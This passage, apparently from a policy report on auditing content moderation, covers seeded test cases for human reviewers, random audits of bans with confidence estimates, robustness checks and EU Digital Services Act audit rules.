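A reviewer who approves every flag adds delay but no protection. Testers could check whether human review works by mixing cases they know to be harmless into the reviewers' ordinary queue. In the earlier example, reviewers could approve no more than 0.1 per cent of false alarms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they meet this limit, they would have to dismiss about 3,000 of these test cases without a mistake, by the rule of three.

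Independent auditors could estimate how many of a company's bans are wrong by reviewing 1,000 of them from scratch, chosen at random and including those nobody appealed. Appeal figures alone cannot show this. If the auditors would reverse 50, about 5 per cent of all the company's bans are probably wrong, give or take 1.4 percentage points. For Anthropic, this would replace a current estimate that ranges from 0.4 to 11 per cent.

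*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) argues that audits should also check whether decisions are free of discrimination, stable over time and hard to manipulate. Auditors could resubmit old cases to see whether the answer changes, rewrite a message in another dialect, or plant a false report. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and forbids auditors' fees that depend on the result. It also requires platforms to publish how often they carried out the decisions of outside bodies, but no comparable rule covers referrals.

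Safeguards against abuse are harder to test, since the people they restrain often control the records. The most informative figures are the numbers of government requests a company rejected, referrals an outside panel stopped, and temporary powers that lapsed on time. Few refusals could mean that applicants are careful. If there are none over several years, an independent body should read a sample of the files.
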